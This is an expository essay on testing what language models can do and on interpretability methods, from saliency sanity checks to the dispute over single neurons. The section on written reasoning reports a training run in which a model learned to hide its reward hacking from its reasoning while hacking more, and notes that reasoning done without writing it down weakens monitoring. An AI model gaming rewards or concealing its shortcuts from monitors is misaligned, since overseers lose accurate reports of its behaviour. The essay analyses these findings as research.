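Here ξ is the hidden trait, such as legal ability, λᵢ is how strongly question i reflects it, αᵢ is a starting level and εᵢ is noise. Scores from two groups are comparable only if members with the same ξ have the same distribution of answers in both groups. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. If a question strongly reflects legal ability in people but mostly reflects memorised text in models, its λᵢ differs between the two groups, and equal scores do not mean equal ability.

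A model can easily get a human-looking score on a personality test. Many of these tests contain opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and reverse the scoring of one of them. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything gets 4 for the first statement and 2 for the second. Its average of 3 falls within the range of human averages on one widely used test, 2.89 to 3.66. Sühr and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Jung and others, in which models' scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality did not predict how the models ranked on related tasks.

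Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, make a similar argument about concepts. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions reveal the mistake. Let F be the set of ways in which people interpret a concept, and f* the correct one. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if

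f ∈ F and f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S together imply f = f*

A keystone for people also works for models if models misunderstand in the same ways as people. It still works if models misunderstand in different ways, as long as no model can pass it with a wrong interpretation.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models can use the concepts they define correctly. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. But when the models had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but filled a gap in such a poem with a word that it then acknowledged did not rhyme.

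In a third task, the models judged whether an example fitted the concept, and they were wrong about 27% of the time. The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.55 because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that guessing would count as 1. Some of the right answers were matters of judgement, such as whether a Reddit post showed a psychological bias. The argument depends on the assumption that a person who can define a concept can also use it, but students sometimes recite definitions they cannot apply. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates do not describe the models of late 2026. The result still shows that a correct definition was weak evidence of understanding in those seven models.

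### Evidence that separates an ability from a shortcut

Animal psychologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did. Geirhos and colleagues recount that rats once found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, though they seemed to be telling apart subtle differences in colour, which rats can barely see. In 1903 the psychologist Lloyd Morgan advised researchers not to explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a simpler one would do. Geirhos and colleagues adapt his rule to machine learning and advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut adequately explains its performance.

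To apply the rule, researchers need tests on which the two explanations predict different results:

strength of the evidence = P(result if the model has the ability) / P(result if it uses the shortcut)

A model that recognises shapes and one that recognises grass are equally likely to label pictures of cows on grass correctly. The ratio is therefore 1, and even a million such pictures would not be evidence for shape over grass. If the developers instead show ten animals on plain white backgrounds, a model that recognises shapes with 95% accuracy gets all ten right 60% of the time. A model that relies on grass has to guess, and with a 50% chance of being right on each picture, it gets all ten right about once in 1,000 tries. Getting all ten right therefore favours shape over grass by about 600 to 1.

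Different tests rule out different shortcuts. Rewording a question can reveal that a model relies on memorised phrases. In the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, models did much better on a river-crossing puzzle when its prompt used a familiar name. New problems rule out memorised answers but may still contain the old shortcut, such as grass in new photographs of cows. A controlled contrast, such as swapping the doctor and the lawyer, changes one thing that should matter and keeps the rest the same. It gives the clearest result, but only about shortcuts that someone has thought of. Success in real use covers conditions that no tester planned, though people may be quietly correcting the model's mistakes.

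Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as high scores. Geirhos and colleagues recommend stress tests on which most current models struggle, because easy tests reveal little. But tests chosen for their difficulty will exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use. A wrong answer may also come from an unclear question or an answer format that the model handles badly.

Freiesleben and Zezulka agree that researchers should not simply give human tests to language models, but they defend testing for general abilities. People use these models for far more tasks than anyone could test, so a score for a broad ability would be useful if it predicted performance on many of them. To justify such a score, researchers need a theory of what the ability consists of and how it relates to other abilities. They also need test questions that represent the behaviour the theory predicts. Psychologists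 have found this difficult to do for human abilities, even after decades of work, and researchers know much less about how language models process information.

### Is reliable performance enough?

Some people object that we shouldn't have to know how a model gets its answers before we credit it with an ability. On their view, a model has an ability if it succeeds reliably across a wide range of conditions, whatever mechanism it uses. We say a calculator can add, even though it doesn't add the way people do, and examiners grade students without examining their brains.

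The evidence about shortcuts is compatible with this view. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on a standard test but fails when conditions change. A model that keeps succeeding as the wording, subject and format change is therefore not relying on a shortcut in that sense. Shortcuts also become a less plausible explanation as the tasks become more varied. If a model had an even chance of finding a shortcut in each of 20 unrelated tests, its chance of finding one in all 20 would be about one in a million. Geirhos and colleagues themselves accept that neural networks can acquire high-level abilities.

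Opponents reply that no set of tests covers every condition. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would pass any test of that length by looking up the answer, and Block concluded that it would have no intelligence. Such a machine would be impossibly large, so it is not a serious rival explanation for a real model's success. A more practical worry is that the 20 tests may be related. If they all come from the web, one kind of memorised text may help with many of them.

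The disagreement matters most when people use a model in untested conditions. Within the tested range, a company that wants its letters translated can judge the translations without knowing how the model works. Outside that range, people have to predict where a model will fail, and the prediction depends on whether the model has learned a rule about shape or one about grass.

### Proofs that a computer can check

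In mathematics, people can sometimes verify an answer without knowing how the model found it. A proof-checking program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier results. Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof wrote Lean proofs for three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A reader can accept these proofs whether or not AlphaProof reasons as mathematicians do.

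People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant. For AlphaProof, experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. If a translation accidentally made a problem trivial, the checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

A checked proof also may not be new. A checker would have accepted correct formal versions of the Erdős solutions that GPT-5 found in the literature in 2025. A checked proof is much stronger evidence of mathematical ability if nobody had solved the problem before, because the model cannot have copied a finished solution. The number of attempts also matters. If a system produces 10,000 candidate proofs and the checker rejects all but one, that proof is just as valid, but it shows what the model and the checker can do together, not how often the model is right on its own.

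Few other tasks have such a checker. Automatic tests of a program cover only some of the ways people may use it, and a diagnosis may take months to confirm. A user who cannot verify each answer has to base their trust on the model's past record and on how closely the new case resembles the old ones.

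## What explanations of a model show about how it works

A doctor who cannot check a model's diagnosis may ask how the model reached it. Developers answer with an explanation method, a procedure meant to show why a model gave an output or how it works inside. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that computing a test score requires only the model's outputs and the right answers. People who also ask for an explanation probably care about something that the training objective and the test metric leave out, such as the fact that some errors do more harm than others.

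### What people want explained

Lipton found five aims for explaining models in the research literature. One is trust. If trust just means expecting the model to be accurate, a good test is enough. If it means handing over control, it also matters which cases the model gets wrong, because people lose nothing by relying on a model that fails only where they would fail too. Some researchers hope that a model's associations will suggest causes they can test in experiments. Others want to know whether the model will work under new conditions, to get information that helps a person decide, or to check that the model's decisions are fair.

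Lipton illustrates the problem with new conditions using a model that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. The model predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Their risk was lower in the data because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care, it would have withheld the treatment that was keeping these patients alive. The asthma rule would have improved the model's score on any test set from the same hospitals, so someone had to see the rule itself to object to it.

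Lipton distinguishes transparency, which means understanding the model's mechanism, from explanations produced after the fact, such as a written justification, a picture or a list of similar cases. People can explain their own decisions only after the fact, and these explanations can mislead. Lipton gives the example of university admissions, where officials have cited applicants' "leadership" or "originality" to explain discriminatory decisions.

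### Are linear models easier to understand?

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Many researchers consider such models easier to understand than neural networks, but Lipton argues that this depends on what they mean by transparency.

If interpretability means understanding the training procedure, linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, because their training provably reaches a single best solution. If it means that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, a linear model with thousands of inputs may be less interpretable than a small network. If it means that each part has an intuitive meaning, a linear model's weights are less suitable than they seem, because they change with the choice of inputs.

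Lipton's example is the association between vaccination and flu, which can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age. Suppose a study covers 1,000 old people, of whom 800 are vaccinated, and 1,000 young people, of whom 200 are. The vaccine halves the risk of flu in both groups, from 20% to 10% among the old and from 2% to 1% among the young. Altogether, 82 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, but only 56 of the 1,000 unvaccinated people do. A linear model given only vaccination status will estimate that vaccination adds 2.6 percentage points to the risk. If it is also given each person's age group, it will estimate that vaccination removes 5.5 points. Both weights describe the data correctly, and a reader who sees only one cannot tell whether the model left out something important.

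Lipton concludes only that linear models are not strictly more interpretable, and a few such counterexamples are enough to show that. He accepts that linear models have a better record in studies of the natural world, though he knows of no theoretical reason why they must.

### Heat maps of a network that has learned nothing

People tend to accept an explanation that matches what they would have looked at themselves. If a heat map of a photograph highlights the bird, a viewer concludes that the network recognised the bird, even though a method that merely traces outlines would highlight it too. Researchers can expose this mistake by applying the same method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the two maps look the same, the original map doesn't show what the trained network learned.

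Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran this control on several popular kinds of heat map. The simplest kind uses the gradient. If S(x) is the network's score for "bird" on an image x, the map is

E(x) = ∂S / ∂x

which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly.

Adebayo and colleagues began with a network trained on ImageNet and made a map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird. They replaced the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers and made the map again, then worked down layer by layer until the whole network was random. At each stage they measured how similar the new map was to the original, both with and without the plus and minus signs that show whether a pixel counts for or against "bird". They repeated the test on smaller networks that classified digits and clothes.

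| Method | How it makes the map | What happened as the weights became random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures the effect of each pixel on the score | The map changed |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer | The map changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back | The map stayed almost the same |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the maps of the two previous methods | The map stayed almost the same |
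| Gradient times input, and integrated gradients | Multiply each pixel's gradient, or an average of gradients, by its brightness | The bird stayed visible, but the signs soon became unrelated to the original ones |

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The network memorised the shuffled labels, getting more than 95% of the training images right, but did no better than chance on new ones. A map of a medical scan that stays the same when the network has learned random diagnoses cannot explain how the scan relates to the real diagnosis. In the test, the gradient maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but still highlighted most of the digit, which an analyst might have found convincing.

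The result in the last row of the table occurs because multiplying gradients by pixel brightness puts the image's outline into the map, whatever the network has learned. Suppose an image has three pixels with brightness 1, 1 and 0. A trained network has gradients of 3, −2 and 5, and a random one has −1, 4 and 2. Multiplying by brightness gives 3, −2 and 0 for the trained network and −1, 4 and 0 for the random one. If the map ignores signs, it highlights the first two pixels and omits the third for both networks, although the trained network is most sensitive to the third. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an ordinary edge detector, which involves no model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

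These tests show only that a method's map depends on the network, so a method that passes them may still be wrong. Failing them may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the images. The researchers made pictures that contained more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A correct map should highlight whichever object determines the answer. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation did this, and their maps differed from those of a random network. The tests therefore give no general reason to prefer one method to the other. But on a photograph of a single bird, a guided backpropagation map that highlights the bird is still very weak evidence that the network has learned about birds.

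### Meaningful features in random language models

For language models, researchers hope to find meaningful parts inside the network. A neuron is a unit that computes a single number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as responding to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, which makes them harder to interpret than if each stood for one concept. In the image network Inception v1, for example, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons.

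Researchers built sparse autoencoders to separate these patterns. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations, a, as a combination of many more features, z, of which only a few are active at once:

z = max(0, Wa + b), and â = Vz

Training adjusts W, b and V to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term keeps the reconstruction, â, close to the original. The second, weighted by λ, keeps most features at zero. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "legal language".

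*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a control experiment in which Heap and others (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and still found features that looked interpretable. One possible reason is that text has structure. A random network scrambles each word in a consistent way, so a feature can respond to one word or topic without the network having learned anything about it. Some features of trained models clearly come from learning, but the usual summary scores often can't show whether a sparse autoencoder has found learned computations or only patterns in the text.

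The paper takes its title from a 2009 brain-scanning experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance, like the random genes that seemed to predict cancer.

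*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment that ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Some activations correlated with whether the review was positive, but a standard correction for multiple tests would remove such weak correlations. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read information from a network's activations, could also tell positive from negative reviews better than chance. The correction doesn't remove this second result, because words like "terrible" affect the activations even if the network does nothing useful with them.

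Researchers should compare a probe's score on a trained network with its score on a random one. If a probe is 80% accurate on the trained network and 72% accurate on the random one, training added only 8 points, even though the probe is 30 points more accurate than guessing at 50%. When *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this comparison to probes, some findings disappeared and the rest became much smaller. Researchers can also use partly trained networks as baselines, or randomise a single block of layers to see whether a finding is specific to that block.

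### Several explanations of one network

An explanation can pass the comparison with a random network even when other explanations are equally good. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and others searched small networks exhaustively in 2025 and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour. They also found such explanations in random networks.

Suppose a network has to answer yes when exactly one of two statements, A and B, is true. Two different rules give the right answer every time:

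(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

A network could compute two rules that give the same answers, each in a separate group of neurons, and answer yes if either group does. One researcher might find the first group, show that it produces every answer on its own, and report that the network uses the first rule. Another might do the same with the second. Switching off either group leaves the answers unchanged, so this test alone would suggest that neither group matters. Ablating redundant parts misleads developers in the same way, including in large language models, where other parts of the network can compensate for the one removed.

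A more targeted intervention can tell the rules apart. The researcher switches off the second group, makes only A true, and forces on the neuron for "A and B". If the remaining neurons follow the first rule, the answer should change from yes to no. The same intervention with the first group's output switched off should change nothing. This shows that the network contains both rules, so it was a mistake to ask which one it "really" uses.

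Many explanations that only predict a network's behaviour, such as probes, fit the same data, just as many classifiers can have the same test score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting researchers to simpler explanations in that case, and using richer interventions when the network itself has several routes that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour.

Some researchers want to find the one true algorithm inside a network. Others accept an explanation that need not be unique, as long as it helps people predict and control the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this second view. It is reasonable when the explanation's purpose is stated, but explanations that agree on every tested input may still make opposite predictions about a new one, so even someone who only wants a useful explanation has to know what range of inputs it has been tested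 on.

### The dispute over single neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and other researchers had misread the original evidence. They had found a car neuron in Inception v1 whose signal seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and concluded that the car concept was hidden among others. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network reads that combination. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he also says that a neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape common to both.

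Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 with later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%, with no change in the network's size or training data. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

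The estimate of 90% depends on several choices. Counting positive and negative poles separately makes neurons look cleaner, because a neuron with unrelated jobs at its two poles counts as two clean poles instead of one mixed neuron. The estimate also depends on how many weak activations researchers include and how broadly they define a job. One neuron grew from detecting the letters "iy" to detecting "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata regards this as a natural extension, but another researcher might count two jobs. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns against treating the number as precise. In 2023, an automated project he started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, but it used a different model and weaker tools.

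A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, supported part of his case with a different measurement in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output, not only at what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix two unrelated subjects, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An earlier automated description of when this neuron fires did not mention "John".

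Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute different concepts in different texts, so the result doesn't show that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. The result also depends on the J-lens, a tool that translates a neuron's contribution into words by averaging over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some of these positions are very noisy and corrupt the average.

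Other evidence favours neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations from one model raised its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%.

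That measurement covered only one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In each of four model families, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token still rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The model in the Goodfire paper also has a part that is always active, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai included that part, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8%.

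Readable neurons also don't guarantee readable connections. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes strong connections between parts of a network that are never active together. Someone reading these connections would think they mattered, but they are irrelevant or even harmful to the model's behaviour. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the best models is still not understood. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because a person can know most words in a language and still not understand a million-page book.

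The three 2026 studies make it hard to argue that single neurons are useless as a unit of study. Nobody has independently confirmed the 90% figure yet, but inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may not show how the model reached its answer, even though it looks like the most direct explanation available. The model produces it by the same process as any other text, and training can change the written reasoning without changing what the model does. Lipton raised this worry in 2016 about systems that learned to explain themselves from human explanations, because their explanations could sound plausible without describing the system's decisions.

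Google observed such a change in a training run where a penalty for reward hacking also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Reward hacking means getting a good grade without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detail from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any released model. During training, words about hacking became 61% less common, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

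The 61% fall is in the count of words, not shortcuts. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, that number rose from 100 to 126. The number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have thought its behaviour had improved greatly when it had become worse.

In a similar run without the mistake, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the other run, although two small runs can differ by chance. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

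Written reasoning is therefore better evidence when it reveals a problem than when it doesn't. When GPT-5.2 wrote down a setting that a programming task did not specify, OpenAI had good reason to suspect that the model had seen the solution before. But a solution can contain a shortcut even when the reasoning mentions none. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 10% of its solutions and never mentions one it didn't take. If it leaves 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned, about 1.2% of the solutions whose reasoning mentions no shortcut still contain one. If it leaves 36.4% unmentioned, about 3.9% do.

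Models are also becoming better at reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This trend is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work. The team now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months, including monitoring a model's internal activations directly.

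### What would count as understanding

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network, and testing how well it answers questions about the network:

error(e) = average of D(answer of e to q, answer of the network to q)

Here e is the explanation, D is the penalty for a wrong answer, and the average is over questions q drawn from a stated collection. The formula has the same form as a model's error on a test set, so an explanation can fail in the same ways. Researchers can fit it to the cases they use to check it, choose questions that are too easy, or compare it with a weak baseline.

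Good questions for testing an explanation of a model cover new inputs and interventions, such as what the network will do if someone switches off a neuron. Zech and colleagues' explanation was that their pneumonia model recognised the hospital. This explanation passed such a test when they made pneumonia equally common in both hospitals' data.

The neuron descriptions by Tigges and colleagues passed several such tests. AI agents studied each neuron and described it in words. Another model, given only the description, could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. For strong activations, it could also estimate how the neuron would respond to each token. Removing a neuron made the model being studied predict text worse, and replacing the neuron's activations with these estimates repaired 73% of the damage that the researchers considered repairable. A model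 could also use the descriptions to write passages that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% accuracy is the weakest of these results, because random text rarely resembles what makes a neuron fire. If the neuron fired in only one passage in 1,000, most of the passages a description picked out at that accuracy would be false alarms. A description of a neuron in a random network might also pass this test, if the neuron happened to respond to a particular word. The repair test is much harder to pass that way, because removing a neuron from a network that has learned nothing would leave almost no damage to repair. The new passages are also strong evidence, because the researchers could not have fitted the descriptions to text that did not yet exist.

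These tests provide little evidence about unusual conditions, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have several unrelated functions. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests trying the descriptions on nonsense, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around its safeguards. The post also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than the simple baseline of reading the prompt.

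Some explanations have beaten simple baselines in practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what made them fire and what they contributed to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as methods that need training.

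Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about computer hacking. The neurons helped show that most of the training methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, even though the models scored lower on a test of it.
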